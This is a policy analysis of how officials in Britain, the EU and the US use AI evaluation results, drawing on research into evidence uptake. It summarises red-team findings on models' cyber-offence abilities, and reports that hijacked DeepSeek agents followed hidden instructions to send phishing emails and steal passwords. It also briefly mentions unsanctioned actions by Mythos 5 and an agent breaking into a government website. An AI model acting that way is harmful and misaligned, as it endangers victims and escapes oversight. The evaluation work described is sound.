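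Voluntary disclosure makes these problems worse. When Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants choose whether to take part in its grading scheme, only 58% of later inspections led to an online grade (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016, *Incomplete Disclosure*). In Los Angeles, scores rose almost as much in cities where display was voluntary as where it was mandatory, but restaurants in the voluntary cities may have expected display to become mandatory soon. AI developers who can keep results private have less reason to prepare for publication.

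The safeguards from Gujarat seem the easiest to copy. A government or an industry-funded pool could pay evaluators and assign them to developers, which would help the private evaluators that now depend on the companies they test. A second team could repeat a random fifth of their tests without warning. That team would need the same model version and the original instructions and settings, but developers do not currently have to provide this access.

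Frontier AI also resembles Gujarat more than Los Angeles because its risks extend to people who do not use the product. People living near a chemical plant cannot avoid its pollution by refusing to buy its dyes. They depend on a regulator that reads the audits and can close the plant or cut off its electricity. Before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator could take either step, but it barely reviewed the audits because it did not believe them.

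## Do officials change their decisions when shown evaluation results?

Officials elsewhere have sometimes used evidence more than Gujarat's regulator used its audits. In the best experiment, Brazilian mayors who learned that a policy worked became more likely to adopt it. But American cities kept only about a quarter of the changes they had tested themselves, and good test results made little detectable difference to which ones they kept.

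A search in late 2026 found no trial that gave officials an evaluation report on an AI model and then tracked their decisions. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with other kinds of research.

### A lesson for Brazilian mayors

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran an experiment at a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in late 2016. They randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. An instructor showed a template for a tax reminder letter and presented trials in which such letters had increased payment, with a main estimate of 12%. Mayors left with a printed summary.

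Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders. The interviewers did not know which mayors the researchers had invited. About 32% of the control group sent reminders. Attending the session raised that figure by 10.3 percentage points, and the effect was nearly the same in tax officials' answers as in mayors' answers.

The 10.3-point estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 21 points. It applies only to mayors who attended, and 38% of those invited did. For every 100 invitations, about four more municipalities sent reminders (0.38 × 10.3).

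It is also unclear what persuaded the mayors. The session gave them a template and took place at the convention of an association they trusted, and Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without the evidence might have worked as well. If so, the mayors relied more on their trust in the source than on the evidence. The researchers had also deliberately chosen a cheap, uncontroversial policy.

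### What American cities kept

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with a "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to government communications. The cities adopted the tested change in 27% of cases, even though they already knew the results from their own trials.

The strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which changes cities adopted. *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* (Collins) reports that cities adopted 30% of the changes with a statistically significant benefit and 25% of those that seemed to make things worse.

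The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had altered a communication it already sent. A reworded letter can go out again the next year, but somebody has to decide to start sending a new one. DellaVigna and colleagues favour organisational inertia over cost as the explanation, because they found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. The experts and practitioners they surveyed had expected evidence to matter more than it did.

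Still, 73 trials are too few to show that results don't matter. According to Collins, adoption rose from 17% in the third of trials where the change had the smallest effect to 38% in the third where it had the largest. The difference was not statistically significant, but each third had only about 24 trials, so the comparison is between roughly four adoptions and nine. An effect of that size would be important, and this study could easily have missed it.

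Officials respond strongly to the size of a programme's effect when making hypothetical choices. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 American local officials pairs of invented programmes with randomly varied descriptions and asked which, if either, they would recommend.

| Difference between programmes | Change in chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect rather than none | +28 points |
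| Favourable rather than unfavourable politics | +8.9 points |
| Low rather than high cost | +5.7 points |
| Statistically significant result rather than an insignificant one | +4.2 points |
| 5,000 participants rather than 20 | +3.2 points |
| Randomised experiment rather than focus group | +2.2 points (could be chance) |

The officials paid little attention to how researchers had obtained a result. They even rated the evidence as more rigorous when the effect was large, although the method was the same. Only 0.7% of the officials contacted took part, and they were probably more interested in research than their colleagues, which makes their inattention to method more worrying.

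An official who looks only at the attack rate in an evaluation would be as alarmed by a high rate from ten runs as by the same rate from a thousand. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments already make high-stakes decisions based on questionable readings of AI test results. Its example is GPQA, a respected science test that people often cite to support inflated claims about models' reasoning. The paper advises officials to ask what someone is claiming, what the test measured, and whether the two match.

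### Good news, bad news and uncertainty

Officials could also respond more to reassuring results than to worrying ones. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested for this with 400 people, most of them recruited at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. Only 21% were policymakers and the rest were researchers or aid agency staff, but they found no significant differences in bias between the groups.

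Participants estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment, saw hypothetical new results, and estimated again. One of these results was randomly set two points better or worse than the person had predicted. The researchers calculated how far people moved towards the new evidence, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way. People moved about 0.17 further when that result was better than predicted. Without answers outside the 0 to 1 range, the gap shrank to about 0.08 and could have been due to chance, so the finding depends partly on whether those answers are included.

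In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues looked for the same bias in 764 Brazilian officials, who guessed the effects of early-childhood programmes and then learned what studies had found. On average, the officials did not respond more to good news than to bad, and about a quarter did not change their estimates at all.

The disagreement matters because a bias towards good news would let published evaluations raise confidence without justification. Take the minister who thinks a model is 70% likely to be safe and is waiting for the result of the weak test. Suppose she responds correctly to a clean report, but moves only half as far as she should after an adverse one. She will end up at about 78% or 53%, and her average confidence will be

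0.81 × 77.8% + 0.19 × 53.4% ≈ 73%.

A well-calibrated reader would average 70%. The "half" is hypothetical, but any tendency to discount adverse reports raises the average. An official who wants to restrict AI may instead welcome an adverse report, which could lower the average.

The two studies' findings are more consistent on uncertainty, which officials seem to underweight. Of the studies the Brazilian officials saw, one had about 11 times as many participants as another. By a simple calculation, officials should have given the larger study about 11 times as much weight relative to their earlier views, but they gave it only 1.8 times as much.

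Vivalt and Coville's evidence on this point is noisier. They estimate that after seeing six new studies, a typical participant would be slightly too optimistic, expecting a gain of 4.5 percentage points where an unbiased reader would expect 4.1. The participant would also be much too certain, being 95% sure that the true effect lay within a range 2.2 points wide, when an unbiased reader's range would be 3.2.

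Participants paid more attention to uncertainty when they had to allocate real money. They divided funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choices. Those who saw wide confidence intervals for cash transfers allocated 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to research. Evaluators might therefore get officials to pay more attention to uncertainty by asking what they would do than by asking what they believe.

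### Making results easier to weigh

How evaluators present a result can change how much officials respond to it. In Vivalt and Coville's study, people gave more weight to precision when shown sample sizes than when shown the equivalent confidence intervals.

*Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022) tested two other aids with 191 US federal employees. Participants read about invented programmes and gave the highest cost at which they would fund each one. A programme's impact depended on how many people it reached, how long the effects lasted and whether it changed the outcomes that ultimately mattered. Participants' valuations rose by only about 0.33% for each 1% increase in impact. If that ratio held over a wide range, they would value a programme with ten times the impact only about twice as highly (10^0.33 ≈ 2.1).

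Showing two programmes side by side raised participants' sensitivity to impact from 0.33 to 0.59. At 0.59, a programme with ten times the impact would seem nearly four times as valuable. A calculator that converted the total cost into a yearly cost per person raised sensitivity from 0.33 to 0.53, although it used only numbers that participants already had. In a similar experiment with the general public, sensitivity started lower, at 0.21, and the aids also increased it.

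Officials may have good reasons, such as a limited budget, not to value programmes in strict proportion to their impact. But the aids changed their answers without changing the facts, which suggests the problem was partly that officials found the programmes hard to compare. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact* recommends describing an existing programme next to a proposed one, and considering several funding proposals together.

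An AI evaluator could easily provide similar aids. For example, AISI's attack rate for GPT-6 Astra is much easier to interpret next to the lower rate for its predecessor. But the aids made officials more sensitive to the numbers without making them better at judging whether the numbers were sound, so an evaluator who wanted to reassure them could choose a worse model for comparison.

### The nearest trials on AI

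Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe an experiment in which they and an AI think tank emailed about 7,300 American state legislators in late 2021. Some legislators received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a face-recognition error. Others received factual information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

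Stories raised engagement by 30% relative to the control group, and factual information worked about equally well. Legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to respond. The experiment measured attention, an early step toward a decision, and the emails did not contain evaluation results. Still, the findings suggest that an evaluator could reach more legislators by explaining what happened in a test than by only describing its work.

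In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, political scientist Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 members of a Southern state legislature on real bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and randomly picked four for each legislator, so he could compare the positions of legislators who had and hadn't been briefed on the same bill. Researchers could test the effect of evaluation reports the same way if enough bills depended on the findings.

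Campaigners have briefed far more politicians about AI than researchers have in trials of this kind. *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* is ControlAI's account of its campaign, which began in September 2024, to meet parliamentarians and ask them to support a statement about the risk of extinction from superintelligence. The campaign was not an experiment, and politicians who agree to meet may already be sympathetic, so the number who sign does not measure how many the briefing persuaded.

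### Reminder letters and dangerous models

In most of these experiments, officials judged public programmes that might help people. Acting on an adverse report about a frontier model usually means restricting a product from one of a few powerful companies, which can dispute the findings and warn of lost investment. A Brazilian mayor could send out reminder letters on his own authority without any such company losing money, while a national decision on AI may need several departments to agree.

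Officials may respond more to bad news when it concerns national security. Someone whose job is to prevent attacks may fear missing a danger more than raising a false alarm, and may know secret information that makes a published finding more alarming. Evaluation results are also harder to interpret than the results of a trial of reminder letters. The trial measures the benefit directly, but after a test of a model's hacking ability, officials still have to judge how likely anyone is to misuse the model and how much damage they could do.

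So neither Brazil's 10 points nor the American cities' 27% can be used to forecast effects on AI policy. The findings on uncertainty, method and presentation probably apply better to AI because they concern how people read numbers, but nobody has tested them on officials reading a safety evaluation.

### Did the result change the decision?

Researchers who study how governments use evidence distinguish between instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use. In instrumental use, a result changes a decision. In conceptual use, it changes how officials understand a problem, perhaps long before they decide anything. In symbolic use, officials cite the result to support a decision they have already made.

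The Brazilian trial measured instrumental use, because the control group showed how many municipalities would have sent reminders anyway. Hjort and colleagues note that the trial could not capture slower influences, such as gradual changes in how people think. The American cities show why adoption alone is weak evidence that a result changed a decision. A city that would have kept its new letter whatever the trial found can still truthfully say that it tested the letter, but the result did not affect its decision.

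A government usually makes only one decision about a particular model, so researchers have no control group and must rely on records. Suppose an evaluator publishes an adverse report in May, and in June a ministry cites it when banning staff from using the model. If the April draft approved the model and the minutes record the report as the reason for the change, the ministry used the report instrumentally. A rule written beforehand that specified which result would lead to a ban would be even stronger evidence. If the April draft already contained the ban and the ministry first cited the report in its press release, it used the report symbolically.

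Conceptual use is harder to document. For example, a ministry that used to ask suppliers only about data leaks might start asking, a year later, whether their models stay within instructions. An incident in the news could have prompted the same question, so researchers would need to compare the ministry's risk assessments over several years and interview the people who wrote them.

Outsiders rarely see officials' drafts and meeting minutes, so they tend to count citations. This can lead them to mistake symbolic use, in which officials cite a report to support a decision they have already made, for instrumental use, in which the report changes the decision. The Belfer Center's 40 cases of documented uptake could include both, as well as conceptual use, in which a report changes how officials understand an issue. Officials could make future counts more informative by writing down, before they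 read a report, what they intend to do and which results would change their minds.

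## What have Britain and the European Union done with evaluation results?

British officials have used AISI's results mainly to warn organisations about cyberattacks. Ministers, a regulator and the national cyber-security agency have cited them, and in November 2026 the prime minister quoted AISI's judgement when he called for an international agreement on AI. No British authority is known to have restricted a model because of an evaluation. The European Union has the legal power to do so, but much less of what evaluators find there becomes public.

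### Nine days in April 2026

On Tuesday 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026), the Trump administration warned bank executives that week to take the model seriously, and the Bank of Canada met banks about it on Friday 10 April. The next day, Bloomberg reported that the Bank of England would discuss Mythos with financial institutions within two weeks. The Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber-security, would also attend.

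AISI (2026) published its evaluation on Monday 13 April. The next day Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, said regulators had to understand the model's implications quickly. In Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026), he traces his alarm to "last Friday", three days before AISI published, when he learned that "Anthropic may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world".

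On 15 April, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote an open letter to business leaders. It coincided with a letter in the Financial Times from the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, who made a similar appeal (techUK, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026).

### What AISI had found

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

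The other test, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Because there were only ten attempts, Mythos's result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

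AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. It could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended networks, because the simulated network had no defenders or defensive software and the test did not penalize Mythos for setting off alarms. Mythos also failed to finish a simulation of an industrial system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

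These weaknesses would mostly make the model look more dangerous than it was, but a limit on computing power had the opposite effect. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), and Mythos was still improving when it reached the cap.

### Did the evaluation cause the ministers' letter?

In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) first mention Anthropic's announcement. They then write that AISI found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before, and that OpenAI had expanded its own cyber programme the previous night. They ask companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain the government's Cyber Essentials certificate and follow the NCSC's advice.

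In their letter, the ministers left out AISI's caveat about well-defended networks. This probably did little harm, because their advice was about basic security and AISI had recommended almost the same things. But someone who read only the letter would overestimate what AISI had shown.

The letter also contains a figure that is not in the Mythos evaluation. Kendall and Jarvis write that, by AISI's assessment, frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* had given the eight-month figure for the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete alone. The faster rate means eightfold growth in a year instead of about 2.8-fold. AISI's list of publications dates its post on the faster rate to May, so the ministers seem to have had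 analysis from AISI that business leaders could not yet check.

This makes it likely that AISI influenced what the letter said. The dates don't show whether AISI also caused the ministers to write it, because AISI is part of Kendall's own department and she could easily have known the results before 13 April. Without drafts or minutes, outsiders can't tell whether the ministers had already decided to write.

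The Bank of England's reaction is the best evidence that the government might have written to businesses even without AISI's evaluation. The Bank had put Mythos on its agenda before AISI published, because of Anthropic's claims. The American and Canadian authorities also acted that week, and Horne was making his own appeal. With its central bank already worried, the government would probably have said something to businesses by mid-April.

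So the evaluation mostly corroborated an existing alarm. That is still useful, because a developer can gain customers and attention by exaggerating what its model can do. Suppose an official who has heard only from Anthropic thinks it 70% likely that Mythos is a real advance. If AISI would get results this strong 90% of the time from a real advance and 20% of the time otherwise, her estimate should rise to

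0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 91%.

The numbers are hypothetical, but they show how an evaluation can matter to someone who is already worried. An evaluation can make a minister willing to repeat a company's claim as fact.

The ministers did use AISI to reassure people about the government itself, writing that AISI gives it an "independently verified, robust assessment" of AI capabilities. A reader could come away less confident in Mythos and in her company's defences, but more confident that officials understood the problem. AISI is independent of Anthropic but not of the ministers who were praising it.

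### Regulators and banks

Six days after the ministers' letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026) told operators of essential services to assess the risks from frontier models and take appropriate action. Natalie Black, a director at the communications regulator, Ofcom, linked to AISI's evaluation but described Mythos as only "incrementally more capable" than earlier models at exploiting vulnerabilities.

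AISI's post gives some support to both her "incrementally" and the ministers' "substantially". AISI found "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag tasks and "significant improvement" on simulated attacks. Since officials summarised a fairly short post this differently, they would probably find a forty-page report even harder to summarise consistently.

Ofcom's letter came closer to having formal consequences than the ministers' did, because the operators already had legal duties to keep their services secure. But Black also cited the ministers' letter, so her letter isn't independent evidence of AISI's influence.

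Financial authorities seem to have relied more on Anthropic. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reports that Mythos dominated the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings. Bailey said there that regulators would need to evaluate the threat to the financial system rapidly, although AISI had published its evaluation only days before. He may have accepted AISI's finding that Mythos could attack a weakly defended network, but a central banker also needs to know whether it could attack a bank.

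On 22 April a group convened by the Bank of England concluded that the industry was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The group's members were judging their own defences, so this is weak evidence that the defences were good. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a more urgent joint statement of 15 May, in which the Bank, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury warned that frontier models already exceeded a skilled human's cyber capabilities, at greater speed and lower cost. CMS links the statement to Anthropic's agreement to brief international regulators on weaknesses that Mythos had found.

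A published evaluation can show a bank that a threat exists, but it can't identify the vulnerabilities in that bank's network. UK banks could have learned more by testing their own systems with Mythos, but at the end of May they still could not get access to it. Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* quotes Bailey as saying that Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis.

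### The NCSC's advice in December

AISI's clearest effect on official guidance came at the end of the year. In April it had said it needed to test models against better-defended networks, and it then built several. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the hardest of these, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research and has no planted route for an attacker.

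OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI again listed many limitations. It had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main security features, and no human defenders were watching. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected systems without first compromising the intermediate machines, which made the attack easier than AISI had intended.

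The NCSC published its own post alongside the result. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. He warned that the test did not prove AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

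This was a better use of an evaluation than the April letter, because Haigh gave readers the caveats along with the warning and told them which of their beliefs to revisit. Still, the NCSC had helped review the design of the simulated network, so it was partly endorsing its own work. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh acknowledged that his practical advice was not new but argued that the urgency was.

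### Parliament and the prime minister

Members of Parliament have had trouble learning which models AISI tests, which makes it hard for them to notice when a result is missing. In October 2025 one MP asked the government to assess the effect of making pre-release testing mandatory. The government replied that AISI worked with developers voluntarily and had tested over 30 models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In January 2026 another MP asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answers that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested.

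Ministers say more when the answer reflects well on Britain. In a House of Lords exchange in June, a minister said AISI was one of the few organisations that had been able to examine Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The most prominent use of AISI's work came on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared before a committee of senior MPs. He quoted a letter from AISI's directors that was published the same day, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the directors concluded that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, although they "remain highly uncertain". They also found no reliable evidence that current safety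 techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

At the hearing, Burnham proposed an agreement among the G20 countries, to be signed at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. One of its principles is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that he also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and that AISI was due to publish proposed technical standards for other countries to discuss.

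Burnham, unusually for a decision-maker, explained what had influenced him. Lianhe Zaobao's *英首相拟推动全球AI监管机制 Anthropic表示支持*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that he credited both AISI's letter and the laboratories' own warnings. He said his position had hardened partly because of conversations on 28 November with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A cyberattack, apparently assisted by AI, had also disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. AISI was therefore one influence among several, and it supplied a general judgement rather than the result of a particular test.

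Incidents can also prompt policy. In October, Narayan announced that the government would develop procedures for responding to incidents involving AI agents. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* reports that he cited the OpenAI agent that had got into an Australian government website.

### Private fixes

AISI may affect safety most directly through the findings it shares privately with developers. According to the annual report of its parent department, AISI identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release (cited in Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). The department has an obvious interest in AISI's success, but Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in October 2025 that they were working with AISI and its American counterpart to strengthen their safeguards (Whittaker, *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier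 AI model security*).

A count of vulnerabilities doesn't show how serious they were or how many the developers fixed. The fixes also support the case for outside testing more than the case for publishing the results. Publishing a flaw before the developer has fixed it could help attackers.

### The dispute over access

All this work depends on developers being willing to hand over their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make them do so, and that granting it that power would require legislation. The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in September 2026.

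Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that the company had declined to let AISI test the model before release, although it had given access to similar American organisations. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had just tested GPT-6 Astra before that model's release.

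Four weeks earlier, AISI had published its critical incident report, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the unsanctioned actions. There is no evidence that the exclusion was punishment for the report. In a letter that ANI quotes, AISI explained that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. The US government had also temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's most capable models in June, so the company had reason to be cautious.

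On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The stated reason was "Because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). AISI's American counterpart has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026).

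The request lasted 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had dropped it. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes the lobbying behind the reversal. On 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all the models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, so it is unclear from his announcement whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. But AISI's December tests of two Astra models with their safeguards switched off suggest that OpenAI, at least, was cooperating closely.

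Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain's voluntary access depends on a foreign government as well as on the companies, and either can end it without giving reasons.

AISI published its adverse findings on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, during the dispute and while the American request was still in force. This is some evidence that dependence on access had not made it unwilling to publish criticism, although outsiders cannot see which findings it might have softened or held back.

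If developers denied AISI access to their closed models, it could still test models that anyone can download. In the summer AISI found that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI would therefore learn some months late what frontier models could do, and very little about the safeguards on closed models.

Narayan told Reuters on 3 August, before the dispute, that Britain would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public (Sandle). A 17-day interruption apparently did not prompt it to do so. Burnham's main proposal in November was an international agreement, which could not be signed for another year.

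### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, attack them to look for weaknesses, and document the results. The Act presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers may do all of this work themselves, and the Act mentions independent external testing only as one option.

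The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Most leading developers signed, though Meta refused.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. It can also do so if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and found none, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception could apply often because there are so few qualified evaluators.

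Signatories also promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to a model after its release, and not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings responsibly. These promises would help with some of the problems in Britain, but they cover only models on the European market. A developer that offered a model only to selected American organisations, as Anthropic reportedly did with Mythos 5.1, might have no obligations to Europe for that model.

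The Commission receives much more information than the public does. Signatories send a detailed report on each model to its AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on sale. The report covers the developer's risk assessment and includes any available reports from external evaluators, or an explanation of why none took part. The public gets at most a summary, which the developer has to publish only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer can leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken its safeguards.

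The Commission can act on the evaluation results it reads. It can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers began to apply on 2 August 2026.

By early December, no formal decision against a frontier model on the basis of an evaluation result appears to have become public. That is weak evidence about how seriously the Commission takes the results, because it had held these powers for only four months. The Act also lets it begin with a "structured dialogue" with the developer, so an evaluation could have led a developer to strengthen a safeguard without anyone outside those talks knowing.

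## What has the United States done with evaluation results?

In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two of its models, a stronger step than any that British or European authorities are known to have taken. The government has not published test results that explain the decision. In the same month, officials told CAISI, the government's evaluator, to stop publishing its assessments of models.

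### More than 40 assessments, few public reports

CAISI has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the three companies agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI access to their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements from 2024 and renegotiated them. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

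The public has seen only a few of the results. In late 2024 the centre, then called a safety institute, and AISI published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Between September 2025 and July 2026 the centre published at least five more reports on particular developers' models, and all five were about models from Chinese companies. They include NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* and *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, which put DeepSeek's model about eight months behind the frontier.

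President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. CAISI's recent reports describe many faults in Chinese models but include very little about what it has found in American ones.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

The first of these reports compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the largest gap in ability was in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

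The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested "agent hijacking", which uses hidden instructions like those in Gray Swan's tracker. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%.

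Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the report showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* highlighted the phrase "adversary AI".

Some of the best-known restrictions on DeepSeek came well before the evaluation. Texas banned it from state government devices in January 2025, and New York did the same in February. In March, Reuters reported that bureaus of the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, had barred DeepSeek from their devices. Restrictions that followed from the evaluation are much harder to find. At most, the evaluation gave officials better evidence for a position that many of them already held.

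The report's framing also gives readers a reason for suspicion. CAISI put safety findings alongside comparisons of price, popularity and how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. The hijacking result matters to any company that wants to build an agent on DeepSeek, whatever its view of China. CAISI also found that the models cost more to run than an American alternative, which is not a safety finding but helped Lutnick present the report as a national victory.

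The jailbreak result also needs a caveat, because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them privately. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on another Chinese model, notes that people who do this can get round the safeguards however robust they are. The gap between 94% and 8% is therefore useful to a business choosing a chatbot for its customers, but less useful for judging the risk from a skilled attacker who can modify the model.

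Other researchers can download the same DeepSeek models and repeat the public tests. That is the best answer to another objection a sceptic could raise, that a Commerce Department evaluator would praise American products whatever it found. But researchers cannot repeat the private tests that CAISI built with universities and other agencies.

### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that about a week later officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who wanted evaluations to give more weight to security. Mythos had made that change seem more urgent.

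Some people who worked with CAISI disliked the instruction. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI told the administration that CAISI was important and publicly called for it to have more resources. David Sacks, a White House adviser, worried that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models.

The halt was not complete. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July, and CAISI and AISI released their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July. The GLM-5.2 report even gives results for American models, as a comparison. On ExploitBench, the test of building working attacks, the scores were:

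| Model | Developer's country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | United States | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | United States | 40.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | United States | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 21.4% |

CAISI had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the scores do not show what an ordinary user could do with the models. The government's figures on Mythos were nevertheless public, in an appendix to a report about a Chinese model.

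According to NIST, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" completed 28.5. NIST's page on the assessment doesn't name those models.

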